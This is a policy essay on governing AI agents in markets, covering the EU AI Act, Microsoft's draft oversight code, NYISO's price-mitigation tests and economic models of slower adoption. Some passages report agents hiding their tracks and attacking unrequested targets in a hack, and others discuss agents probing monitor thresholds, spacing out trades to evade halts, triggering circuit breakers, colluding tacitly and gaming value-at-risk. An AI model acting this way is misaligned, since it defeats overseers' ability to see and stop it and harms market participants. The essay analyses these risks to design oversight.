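Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar. The Article also requires measures to keep them aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign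 oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties do not apply yet. The Act came into force in August 2024, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that EU lawmakers have since delayed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as machinery.

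Even then, the duties may not apply to many agents. A system counts as high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or if its provider intends it for one of eight listed areas, including education and the administration of justice. The list covers credit scoring but not share trading or moving savings between banks. Gardhouse and colleagues also conclude that the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to agents meant to work largely without people.

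Article 14 also concerns one system at a time. It supports the principle that people should be able to intervene, but it does not make anyone responsible for monitoring the combined behaviour of several systems.

### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own AI models in September 2026. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* describes the code's single overriding objective as keeping meaningful control of AI in human hands. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that the code takes precedence over the policies of the business that operates the model, which in turn take precedence over the user's instructions. Neither the business nor the user can override the code's "Human Control Requirements".

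Under these requirements, a model must accept any attempt to interrupt it, correct it or shut it down. It must not set its own goals, obtain more access than its task needs, hide records of its actions from human auditors, or continue after its authorisation expires. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, a model that cannot finish a task without breaking a rule should fail the task. Under the draft, safety may mean "compromising on ultimate generality, autonomy, or capability", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 2%*.

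Microsoft linked the code to recent incidents. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, told Reuters that a July hack of the AI platform Hugging Face was "a warning shot". Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* reports that roughly 700 OpenAI agents were involved and that they sometimes tried to cover their tracks. A rule against hiding records is directly relevant to such a case, because people need to see what agents are doing in order to stop them.

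Microsoft's "Humanist AI" code of conduct is so far a statement of intent. The company has not trained its current models on the code, and planned to revise it after a six-week public consultation and use it from 2027. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* reports that Microsoft calls the code a "north star" and acknowledges that written objectives cannot by themselves make a model behave as intended.

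If the code worked, every agent would stop when told to, which would make human intervention more effective. But the code would not specify when to intervene, and savings agents that obeyed it perfectly could still empty a bank. In its consultation, Microsoft asked how situations with many agents should affect the code and where the code's language was too vague to evaluate. The second question matters for writing standards that machines can apply.

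### The November 2026 dispute

In late November, AI companies began arguing over how much authority people should ever give to AI. The argument started with Madison Mills's Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026). People familiar with Anthropic's internal discussions told Mills that some employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. They reason that refusing becomes irrational, or even unethical, once AI is demonstrably better at preventing disasters. Proponents compare this to self-driving cars, which they think should replace human drivers if statistics show that the cars are safer.

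Rival executives had already objected to the general idea of a handover to AI without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Axios that expecting a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcomed it.

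Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as everyone else. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, an AFP story, notes that he did not address his earlier remarks in his reply, including one from February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Madison Mills also reported that he thinks people should stay in charge in many other cases, even if they make worse decisions.

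In his reply, he distinguishes AI governing society, which he rejects, from AI completing a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He favours automating many such tasks, but would consider limits where automation destroys jobs too quickly or where AI builds its own successors without meaningful human supervision.

Overseeing a market involves both performing tasks and governing people. Finding an unusual pattern in a million transactions is a task, and nobody loses a right when a machine does it. Freezing withdrawals is closer to governing, even when it lasts only ten minutes, because it binds people who never asked for this oversight and may disagree with the freeze. The comparison with cars also fails here, because passengers all want to arrive safely and accident statistics can show which driver is better at that, while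 savers, borrowers and banks want different things from a freeze.

Castro also cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance or politics any more. People could then keep the formal right to intervene while relying entirely on machine output to decide when to use it. Human control therefore requires officials who understand the markets they oversee and a law that gives them the final decision.

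### What this position permits

Keeping oversight with people allows a great deal of automation. Automated systems might be "needed" as instruments, first responders or final authorities. Defenders of human oversight can accept instruments, such as the monitoring tools proposed for the FCA, but must reject final authorities. They may disagree about first responders.

At the hypothetical bank, a program could raise the alarm once a tenth of the ready cash had gone, 40 seconds into the run. A duty officer would then have six minutes to choose among prepared options, such as raising the bank's rate, borrowing against its loans or asking the payment network to slow transfers, and would have to answer for the choice. The officer might still choose badly, but choosing from a prepared list in six minutes is far easier than starting from nothing.

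A strict defender of human oversight would require a person to order every halt, and would accept that some collapses will be too fast to stop. A more flexible defender would allow an automatic pause if a named official had set its trigger, could lift it at any time and was accountable for false alarms. The flexible version copes better with sudden collapses, but the official would answer for halts they had not personally judged. It therefore keeps responsibility with people only if the official understands the trigger well enough to defend it.

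## The case for codified rules

Advocates of codified rules argue that a well-designed market can prevent much of the harm that an overseer would otherwise have to catch. A speed limit works only if somebody enforces it, but a roundabout slows every driver without enforcement. Similarly, a market's software can reject certain orders, or make them unprofitable, before anyone has to notice and judge them. Advocates therefore reject premise 5, the claim that only automated overseers will suffice.

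Some of these are allocation rules, which determine who gets what, such as which of several agents gets the last room in a hotel. Others are conduct rules, which determine what a participant may do, such as how far a seller may raise its price.

### Rules about who gets what

Some harm at machine speed comes from rules that reward whoever arrives first. The hypothetical bank paid withdrawals in order of arrival, so the fastest 200,000 savers got all their money. It could instead collect a day's orders and divide its cash among them in proportion to their size. With $2 billion in cash and $3 billion in orders, each saver would receive about $6,667 of their $10,000 that evening and the rest once the bank had raised more money. An agent would then gain nothing by being a second faster. Frightened savers would still have a reason to withdraw, because those who placed no order would get no cash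 that day.

The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a similar change for share trading in 2015, called frequent batch auctions. Most exchanges process orders one at a time. If a dealer is offering 1,000 shares at $10.01 when news makes them worth $10.10, the first trader to reach the exchange buys them all and gains $90 before the dealer can withdraw the offer. Trading firms therefore spend heavily on tiny gains in speed. In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then executes them together at the single price where supply matches demand. Several traders would have to outbid one another for the dealer's shares, so the price would rise towards $10.10 and most of the reward for speed would disappear.

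Batch auctions might also hinder tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without any agreement. They need to notice quickly when one of them cuts its price, and punish the cut by lowering their own. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, suggests frequent batch auctions, random clearing times and less detailed public data as ways to obscure who cut prices and delay the punishment. But batch auctions do nothing about herding. If every agent wants to sell, the price at which supply matches demand will be very low.

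Other allocation rules aim at fairness. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues adapt an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Each user starts with the same amount of a special currency, and the users' agents bid for shared resources such as computing power, datasets and priority in a queue. The result is fair if no user would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own, a condition known as Dworkin's envy test.

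Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 tokens to spend on ten hours of computing time and ten datasets. Ana values an hour at three points and a dataset at one, and Ben values them the other way round. If every item costs ten tokens, Ana buys all the hours and Ben buys all the datasets. Each gets 30 points and would get only 10 from the other's purchases, so neither would want to swap. If an official had divided everything equally, each would have had 20.

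An auction like this could reduce the need to watch for powerful agents taking more than their share. But Tomašev and colleagues point out that more capable agents might bid more cleverly or get more use out of what they win, and that people without agents would be left out. A cheat could also collect several starting allowances by posing as several people. To prevent this, the researchers suggest requiring proof of personhood for certain allocations, a credential showing that an account belongs to a unique human. Existing systems check this by methods such as scanning irises or mapping who vouches for whom.

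Fees can discourage actions that burden others. Economists call a fee equal to the harm an action does to other people a Pigouvian tax. *Distributional AGI Safety* gives the example of a database that many agents search. An agent that fills it with near-duplicates makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate, so Tomašev and colleagues would have software compare each submission with the existing entries and charge more for repetition. If adding a duplicate saves an agent 2 cents but costs 10,000 others a thousandth of a cent each, the total harm is 10 cents, and a 10-cent fee would make adding it no longer worthwhile. The researchers also consider a tiny tax on every interaction between agents, to discourage floods of messages and rapid-fire haggling, though they say this has downsides.

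The fee is difficult to calculate. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that repetition is sometimes useful, and that each kind of problem would need its own way of estimating the value of information. A fee to prevent a bank run would be even harder to set. The hypothetical bank can pay the first 200,000 withdrawals but not the next one, so the right fee depends on how many savers have already withdrawn their money, and a person or system has to keep count.

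### Rules about what agents may do

The most ambitious conduct rule is that agents should obey the law. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design agents to refuse illegal actions even when their owners ask for them. If this worked, it would prevent much fraud and theft without anyone watching each transaction.

It would do less about aggregate behaviour, because much of the harm comes from legal actions. Every saver in the bank example was entitled to withdraw. Competition law in the United States and Europe generally requires some agreement or contact between sellers before it treats high prices as collusion, so pricing agents could keep prices high without breaking the law. Brunnermeier suggests that the law could hold firms liable for outcomes and make them prove their innocence. The rule would then cover the harm, but firms would need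 some way to predict what their agents and other firms' agents might cause together.

Simpler rules limit what an agent can do. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, each agent registers a role, such as "data analyst", and the market's software gives it only the tools and data that the role requires. An analyst agent could not place a trade, so nobody would need to check whether its trades were sensible. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, an agent can also carry verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about its record from a marketplace or other issuer. Regulators could revoke the credentials of agents that break the rules, and might make it illegal to deal with unregistered ones.

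A bond deters cheating only if the agent's owner expects to lose more from it than the agent could gain. Suppose an agent could gain $1,000 by cheating, and the overseer that Tomašev and colleagues propose catches one cheat in ten. The owner's expected loss is then a tenth of the bond, so the bond must be more than $10,000. If the overseer caught half of all cheats, anything over $2,000 would be enough. Weak detection therefore makes bonds expensive for honest participants too, and might exclude small participants.

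These rules can make each agent more trustworthy, and they let investigators hold someone responsible. But they still apply to each agent separately. To prevent harm from what agents do together, a conduct rule has to refer to the state of the market as well as the agent.

### New York's electricity market

New York already has such a rule. The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO) runs the state's wholesale electricity market with software that sets new prices about every five minutes. Power stations submit offers, each with a quantity and a price. The software accepts the cheapest offers until supply meets demand, as far as the transmission lines allow. Every seller at a location receives the price of the last offer needed there.

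A seller can exploit this auction when buyers cannot do without its power. If the lines into a city are full, power stations elsewhere cannot compete, and a local station may be able to ask for many times its costs. The tariff, NYISO's binding rulebook, calls this economic withholding. According to NYISO's *Purpose and Objectives* (2019), a draft of the relevant tariff section, the remedies should correct serious distortions of competition "while avoiding unnecessary interference with competitive price signals".

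NYISO's *Criteria for Imposing Mitigation Measures* set two tests, and NYISO may intervene only if an offer fails both. The conduct test compares the offer with the station's reference level, an estimate of the price it would offer in a competitive market. The preferred estimate uses the station's accepted offers from competitive periods in the previous 90 days, adjusted for fuel prices. NYISO takes the mean or the median, whichever is lower, so a single high offer does little to raise the reference level. If four accepted offers were $40 and one was $140, the mean would be $60 and the median $40, so the reference level would be $40.

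The offer fails the conduct test if

*B* − *R* > the lower of 3*R* and $100,

where *B* is the offer and *R* the reference level, both in dollars per megawatt-hour. Offers below $25 always pass.

The impact test asks whether the offer matters to anyone else. NYISO's computer models estimate the price with the suspicious offer, *P*, and without it, *P*₀. The offer fails if

*P* − *P*₀ > the lower of 2*P*₀ and $100.

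Suppose an area needs 850 megawatts for an hour. Station A offers 600 megawatts at $30. Station B can supply 300 megawatts and has a reference level of $40. Station C offers 200 megawatts at $180. If B's owner offers its power at $40, the software takes all of A's output and 250 megawatts of B's, and the price is $40. But the owner knows that the area cannot do without B and that C is expensive, so it asks for $170. The software still has to use B, and the price becomes $170. Buyers would pay $144,500 for the hour instead of $34,000.

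B's offer is $130 above its reference level. The limit for the conduct test is $100, since that is lower than three times the reference level ($120), so the offer fails. The price has also risen by $130. The limit for the impact test is $80, since twice the competitive price is lower than $100, so the offer fails that test too. NYISO replaces B's offer with its reference level, and the price returns to $40. If C had offered 300 megawatts at $45, enough to replace B entirely, B's $170 offer would still have failed the conduct test but barely moved the price, and NYISO would not have replaced it.

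Software applies both tests automatically only in constrained areas, which transmission limits can cut off from outside competition. New York City can be one of them. The test limits there may be lower than those in the example, because NYISO also calculates a local threshold from the area's average price and the number of hours in the past year when its lines were congested. The software skips the extra calculations when prices are too low for anyone to fail. Under a draft of NYISO's procedure, a correction in the real-time market lasts for the full hour in which the tests trigger it. Outside constrained areas, staff must normally try to contact the seller and hear its explanation before they intervene.

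People also correct the software's mistakes. A station whose fuel has suddenly become expensive can tell NYISO in advance, and NYISO will raise the station's reference level. If the station reported an accurate price in time but NYISO had not finished checking it, staff must repeat the test later, restore the original offer if it passes, and recalculate the payment. An automatic first response is acceptable here partly because it affects only money, which NYISO can repay.

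The market also has a human monitor, the consulting firm Potomac Economics. According to Potomac Economics' *New York ISO*, the firm reports directly to NYISO's board and looks for harmful conduct and for market rules that distort the outcome. *Affidavit of Dr. Pallas LeeVanSchaick* (2021), by the firm's director for New York, lists the monitor's duties, which include commenting on how NYISO applies its rules and advising on reference levels. The monitor also publishes an annual report that evaluates the market's performance, identifies flaws and recommends design changes, according to LeeVanSchaick's *Highlights from the 2025 State of the Market Report* (2026). Software can thus act on an offer before it sets the price, while people spend months considering whether the thresholds and the auction work well.

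The arrangement shows that a codified rule can respond to a combined effect, since the impact test measures the market's price. But the rule needs a reference level, *R*, which NYISO can set because it can estimate a power station's costs from its fuel and equipment. It is much harder to say what a share ought to cost, and there is no reference level for how many savers ought to withdraw on a given day. NYISO also deals with the owners of large, immobile machines, who are easier to find than the owner of an agent on the open internet.

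### Blunt rules and a human fallback

New York's rules are detailed, with separate thresholds for different places, products and types of equipment. Brunnermeier, a Princeton economist, thinks regulators may have to move toward less detailed rules. He made the argument in August 2026 at the Jackson Hole symposium, an annual meeting of central bankers.

Economists have long studied asymmetric information, in which one party to a deal knows something the other does not. The seller of a used car may know that its brakes are bad, but the buyer knows what brakes are and can ask a mechanic. Brunnermeier is concerned with what he calls asymmetric understanding. An AI system trained on human writing may predict people's responses well, while people cannot translate how it makes decisions into their own concepts. Asking questions or hiring an expert would then not be enough.

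Brunnermeier illustrates this with a 2016 game of Go between the champion Lee Sedol and DeepMind's program AlphaGo. Professional commentators thought AlphaGo's 37th move was a mistake and understood its value only later. He imagines trading agents manoeuvring a central bank in a similar way. They might arrange their investments so that, by the time officials understood the pattern, letting the traders fail would endanger everyone else, making a rescue unavoidable.

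Brunnermeier argues that fine-tuning the rules is a losing strategy if regulators understand less than the agents they regulate. Every exception and adjustable formula gives the agents something to exploit in ways the regulators cannot predict. Case-by-case decisions do not solve this, because agents could learn the pattern in them. He therefore favours simple rules that leave officials little discretion.

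At the hypothetical bank, a finely tuned rule might set the required cash according to each agent's owner, software and past behaviour. A bank could then look for agents that the formula wrongly treated as loyal. A blunt rule would require a dollar of cash for every dollar that agents manage, leaving the bank with $1 billion less to lend even if nearly all of those agents would have left the money there. Brunnermeier acknowledges that blunt rules penalise good and bad risks alike and calls them "a retreat".

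He would also split markets into a fast venue dominated by AI and a slow one for simple orders. The slow venue would keep human traders in practice, and people could go on trading there if the fast one failed. But each venue would have fewer buyers and sellers than a single market, which would make trading more expensive on ordinary days.

He also distrusts kill switches. Algorithms supply most of the willing buyers and sellers in modern markets. If a regulator turned them off, many investors would lose the trades that protect them from losses, and few people would be able to take the algorithms' place. He argues that once a society depends on AI trading, regulators cannot realistically switch it off. A working slow venue for human traders would make the threat of a shutdown more believable, since the regulator could move essential trading there. He accepts that circuit breakers have helped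 to contain crashes, but warns that agents might learn to trigger them deliberately, for example to freeze out a rival.

Brunnermeier presents all this as preparation for an extreme scenario, and thinks AI's benefits to finance probably outweigh its risks. The Go example counts slightly against him, because experts did come to understand the move, though in markets they might not do so before the damage was done. The human venue would need protection too. People could place slow orders on the advice of AI systems, and if the same shares traded in both venues, a collapse in one would quickly frighten investors in the other.

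### Secret or public thresholds

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind also expect agents to exploit fixed rules, for example by spacing out their transactions to avoid a halt. Their monitor would therefore have hidden, changing thresholds, which they compare to the practice of financial auditors. They would tell agents nothing about how the monitoring works.

Brunnermeier agrees that predictable rules help an opponent, and he sees some case for more secrecy. But he thinks agents would work out whatever officials tried to hide. In the slides for his talk, he shortens the advice to "no hidden rules". The only uncertainty he expects to last is genuine randomness within limits the authority has announced.

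An example shows how randomness differs from secrecy. Suppose a monitor halts any agent that sends more than a certain number of orders a second, and agents know only that the limit is between zero and 1,000. An agent can try 500, then 750 if nothing happens or 250 if it is halted. Each attempt halves the range, so ten attempts locate a fixed limit to within about one order a second. Suppose instead that the authority announces it will draw a new limit at random each morning, between 500 and 1,000. An agent that sends 750 orders a second then has an even chance of crossing the limit, however many limits it has tested on previous days. It can be sure of avoiding a halt only by staying below 500.

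The two recommendations therefore differ less than they first appear to. DeepMind's researchers assume that an operator can keep its thresholds secret and change them faster than agents learn them. If the operator picks new thresholds in some regular way, agents may learn the method too. Brunnermeier assumes that agents are better at inferring rules than officials are at hiding them, and neither paper tests which assumption is true. The answer probably depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Penalising a known owner for each halt would discourage repeated attempts, but an owner who can send disposable agents that share what they learn could make many attempts with almost no penalty.

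Thresholds also serve different purposes. Sellers who can lose money for an excessive offer should be able to find out beforehand what counts as excessive. NYISO publishes its limits on offers, and even the thresholds it uses to screen the fuel prices that sellers report. Secrecy is easier to defend when a threshold only determines whose records an investigator will read. Tomašev and colleagues want to hide the triggers for intervention itself, which means a business could lose a day's trading under a rule it had no chance to follow.

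### What rules leave to overseers

The electricity example also shows that a precise rule can be incomplete. If station B asks for $139 instead of $170, its offer is $99 above its reference level and passes the conduct test under the general thresholds. The price still rises from $40 to $139, and buyers pay $84,150 more for the hour. A lower local limit might catch this offer, but it would still allow smaller increases.

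NYISO's tariff leaves this problem to people. Roughly, if conduct stays below the thresholds but departs significantly from competitive behaviour and at least doubles a price, NYISO must ask the federal energy regulator for permission to act unless it finds a legitimate explanation. The software could not decide whether an explanation is legitimate, because the term has no numerical definition.

Codified rules also turn measurements into targets. Brunnermeier gives the example of value-at-risk, a common measure of how much an investor could lose on a bad day. At the 99 percent level, it leaves out losses that happen less often than one day in a hundred. A trading system that earns $1 million on 199 days out of 200 and loses $150 million on the other makes $49 million over the whole period, but its value-at-risk does not reflect the loss. A system told to maximise profit while keeping value-at-risk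 low might find this strategy without any intention to deceive. If thousands of systems found it, their rare bad days might coincide.

NYISO's rules contain several precautions against similar behaviour. A station that cannot ask for a high price might withhold some of its output instead, so NYISO separately limits unexplained reductions in supply. A station might also exaggerate its fuel costs to raise its reference level. If NYISO finds that a seller's reports were biased in the seller's favour, it stops using them for 30 days, then 60 for a second finding and 120 after that. Sellers may not report part of a fuel cost under another heading to avoid the screening. These provisions do not show how often anyone tried such things, but they show how a rule about one number grows into rules about everything that affects it. This is a difficulty for Brunnermeier's proposal, since a blunt rule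 may not stay blunt once people find the gaps in it.

Enforcing the rules still requires some of the monitoring they were supposed to replace. Someone must check fuel invoices, confirm that an agent's owner exists and decide whether a bond is forfeit. But this job may be much smaller than a general overseer's. An official checking whether a station really paid $6 for its gas can ask for a receipt, while an overseer told to prevent harmful market behaviour must first work out what to look for.

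The rules therefore leave two tasks, checking facts and finding out when a rule has stopped working. Ordinary software is a good candidate for the first, with people handling disputes. The second is harder, because agents may comply with a rule perfectly while doing damage that it does not measure. New York relies on a human monitor for this, which is feasible at the scale of its market. Brunnermeier doubts that people alone could do it if agents became much harder to understand. He wants simple rules but also proposes that no company should release an AI model or AI-based financial product to the public until the supervisor has a more capable model of its own.

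## The case for slowing deployment

Brunnermeier's last proposal would delay new AI products until supervisors had caught up. Others defend delay in its own right. They argue that companies and governments choose how fast agents spread and how much business agents do, so the forecast in premise 1 need not come true on schedule.

There are three ways to slow down. AI companies could take longer to build stronger models. Companies could deploy agents more gradually, by choice or because regulators require it, limiting who may use the agents and for what. Exchanges and payment networks could make deployed agents transact more slowly, as batch auctions do.

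In the hypothetical bank run, savers' agents only compare two interest rates and order a transfer. Existing models can already do this, so a delay in building stronger ones would not prevent the run. Slower deployment could prevent it if a regulator kept the agents' share of deposits below one fifth, the level at which the bank becomes vulnerable. Slower development of stronger models matters more for harms that depend on skill, such as a group of agents breaking into other companies' computers.

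### What the advocates ask for

Calls for institutions to catch up are more common than calls for AI to wait. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement called "We Must Act Now". Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, prints its three points:

1. AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years.
2. The resulting economic change could exceed that of the Industrial Revolution and happen much faster. Many people could lose their jobs, but living standards could also rise greatly.
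3. Economists, officials and the heads of technology companies should start work at once on studying these changes and on building the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people and benefiting society.

The statement's signatories ask for faster adaptation, not for AI to be built or deployed more slowly. The statement names no rule, regulator or deadline, and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it. The link to slower deployment comes from Anton Korinek, one of its organisers and an economist on leave at Anthropic. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), he says that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, while AI "may give us only a few years". If that is right, either institutions must adapt much faster than before or the technology must arrive more slowly.

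Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, has also warned that guardrails are lagging behind AI. Nikhil Rathi, chief executive of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, has said that the ordinary rule-making cycle cannot keep up with the technology. His remark does not by itself support slowing deployment, because a regulator could instead rely on general principles that need updating less often.

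In June 2026, Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described political institutions as very slow. By September he wanted the technology to slow down too. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it now helps to build its own successors. The second is the Hugging Face hack, in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

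Under what Amodei calls pacing, companies could keep training models, but they would have to take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. People proposed slowing AI as early as 2023, but Amodei thinks this made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He now believes that an extra year or two, spent well, could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is mostly about building models, while the best-developed argument about deployment comes from economics.

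### Why waiting can pay

Economists have long known that waiting has value when a decision is hard to undo and more information is coming. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this idea to AI. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, also signed the July statement.

Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw. If it does, the harm comes to light at a random date, in an event they call a disaster. Every sector using the technology then suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. For example, schools might be unable to withdraw chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong.

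Nobody knows at the start whether there is a flaw, but each year without a disaster makes one less likely. Write *μ* for the probability that the technology is flawed and *λ* for the yearly rate at which a flaw would come to light. Then *μ* falls at the rate

*λμ*(1 − *μ*).

In the numerical example, the probability that a flaw exists (*μ*) starts at 20 percent. An existing flaw would appear at a rate (*λ*) of 5 percent a year, so it would take 20 years on average. After 20 years without a flaw appearing, *μ* is about 8 percent, and after 40 it is about 3 percent.

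A planner who cares about everyone's income switches a sector once the extra output is worth more than the expected loss. When both technologies suit the sector equally well, the condition is

*N* − *O* > *μλη* × [*O*/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − 1)*N*/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)].

The sector's yearly output is *N* with the new technology and *O* with the old, and these outputs grow at rates *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ. *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and *δ* is the yearly damage as a multiple of the new technology's output. The discount rate, *ρ*, is how much less the planner values income for each year it is delayed.

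The left side is this year's gain from switching. On the right, *μλη* is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and traps the sector. The bracketed term is what the sector would then lose, which is all the future output of the old technology plus any damage that exceeds what the new technology still produces.

Acemoglu and Lensman set the discount rate at 4 percent. The two technologies start out equally productive, and the old one grows at 2 percent while the new one grows at 2.6. After a disaster, half of the sectors that have switched would be stuck with the new technology, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the new technology produces about 112.7 for every 100 the old one produces. A sector whose damage would equal its output should switch, because its expected loss is 10.5 a year against a gain of 12.7. A sector whose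 damage would be twice its output has an expected loss of 27.5, so it should wait. By year 40 the gain has grown to 27 and that sector's expected loss has fallen to 11.5, so it should have switched some years earlier.

On these numbers, the first sectors switch after about 18 years and the last after about 40. If the new technology grows at 3.8 percent instead, the first sectors switch after about nine years, but full adoption takes almost 60. Faster growth means more damage if the technology turns out to be flawed. It also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay has little effect on total value. This result depends on the damage being severe. When a sector's damage would be less than its output, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

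The 40-year figure depends on the model's assumptions and is not a forecast. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20 percent by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, and they stress how uncertain all these quantities are. The model also assumes that the technologies start out equal, so the planner loses very little by waiting in the early years. An AI system that was already much better than the old method would be worth adopting sooner.

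The result about firms depends less on the exact numbers. A firm that would bear only part of the damage switches earlier than the planner would. The sectors that switch first may even be the most dangerous, if the harm falls mainly on other people. Savings agents have this problem, because each saver gains $25 a year while the cost of a failed bank falls mostly on others.

A government could correct this with a separate Pigouvian tax on each sector, but it would need to know in detail how much damage each might do. A uniform tax is easier to set, though it cannot change the order in which sectors switch. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider a regulatory sandbox, in which low-damage sectors may adopt freely while the others must wait until a set date. For agents, this might mean sorting invoices now and moving deposits only later.

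### Harms that appear only in use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the flaw at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. They consider this reasonable because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that only real use reveals the harm, and reaches nearly the opposite recommendation.

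His model has two periods. Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, and that there is a 28 percent chance that it is harmful and does damage of 4. A benefit in the second period counts for 90 percent of one now. On the first period alone, adoption is a mistake, because the expected damage of 1.12 exceeds the benefit. But full adoption shows for certain whether AI is harmful, so people give it up if it is and enjoy a second benefit if it is safe. The 72 percent chance of that second benefit is worth about 0.65 today. The expected net benefit over both periods is 0.53, so they should adopt AI everywhere at once.

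If people could never undo adoption, the best level of adoption in the first period would be about 42 percent of the full extent under Gans's equations. People would learn something from this while limiting how much harm they could be stuck with. The disagreement between the two models therefore depends on whether the harms of each use of AI show up without wide use and whether people can withdraw that use.

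In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a middle course. A regulator would first decide whether to release a system immediately or try it in a sandbox. After a trial, it would use the results to decide whether to release the system to the public or withdraw it.

Aggregate behaviour is hard for all of these schemes to handle, because a trial can be too small to cause any harm. Suppose the hypothetical bank's regulator lets agents manage 5 percent of deposits, then 10, then 15. At each of these levels, the bank has enough cash to pay out however the agents behave. A regulator who took each year without trouble as evidence of safety would grow more confident all the way up to 20 percent, where the danger starts.

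The regulator could learn more by measuring *f*, the fraction of the agents' money that leaves before the bank can respond. At 5 percent of deposits, agents manage $500 million. If a rival raised its rate and $450 million left within ten minutes, *f* would be 0.9, and the earlier formula would predict that the bank could run out of cash once agents managed about 22 percent of its deposits. Gradual deployment would then have given the regulator several steps' warning. This estimate of *f* could be too low, since agents might start reacting to one another's withdrawals as their numbers grew. Someone would also have to collect the withdrawal data from the beginning.

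### Reforms after the 2010 crash

Extra time is worth having only if institutions use it. The US share market offers a test because regulators there learned of a serious problem on a known date, with the flash crash of 6 May 2010.

City A.M.'s *SEC approves circuit breaker rules to ease flash crash fears* reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, approved new trading pauses while the flash crash was still unexplained. Exchanges had to stop trading in any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10 percent or more within five minutes.

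Its replacement took years. According to *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved* (Nazareth, Citera and colleagues, 2012), the SEC approved price bands for individual shares on 31 May 2012, as a one-year pilot to start the following February. The bands pause trading in a share when its price swings too fast.

The slowest reform was the consolidated audit trail, a single record of orders and trades in US shares. The SEC explained that no such database existed. Each exchange kept records to its own standards, so anyone studying the whole market had to collect and merge them. SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* gives the early dates, IFLR's *PRIMER* gives those for 2016 and 2020, and Newsfile's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports the latest step.

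| Date | Step | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May 2010 | SEC proposes the consolidated record | 20 days |
| 31 May 2012 | SEC approves price bands for single shares | 2 years |
| 18 July 2012 | SEC adopts the rule requiring the record | 2 years 2 months |
| 4 February 2013 | Planned start of the price bands | 2 years 9 months |
| 30 September 2014 | Exchanges and other self-regulatory bodies submit a plan for the record | 4 years 5 months |
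| 15 November 2016 | SEC approves the plan | 6 years 6 months |
| 22 June 2020 | First stage of reporting begins | 10 years 1 month |
| 20 November 2026 | SEC proposes restructuring the record and taking direct control of it | 16 years 6 months |

The SEC proposed the record within three weeks of the crash, but the first data took a decade to arrive. Regulators could copy a simple threshold from existing circuit breakers, but a shared record required many competing firms to agree on formats, costs and control. A monitor of agents' combined behaviour would need a similar record that also identified the agents' owners.

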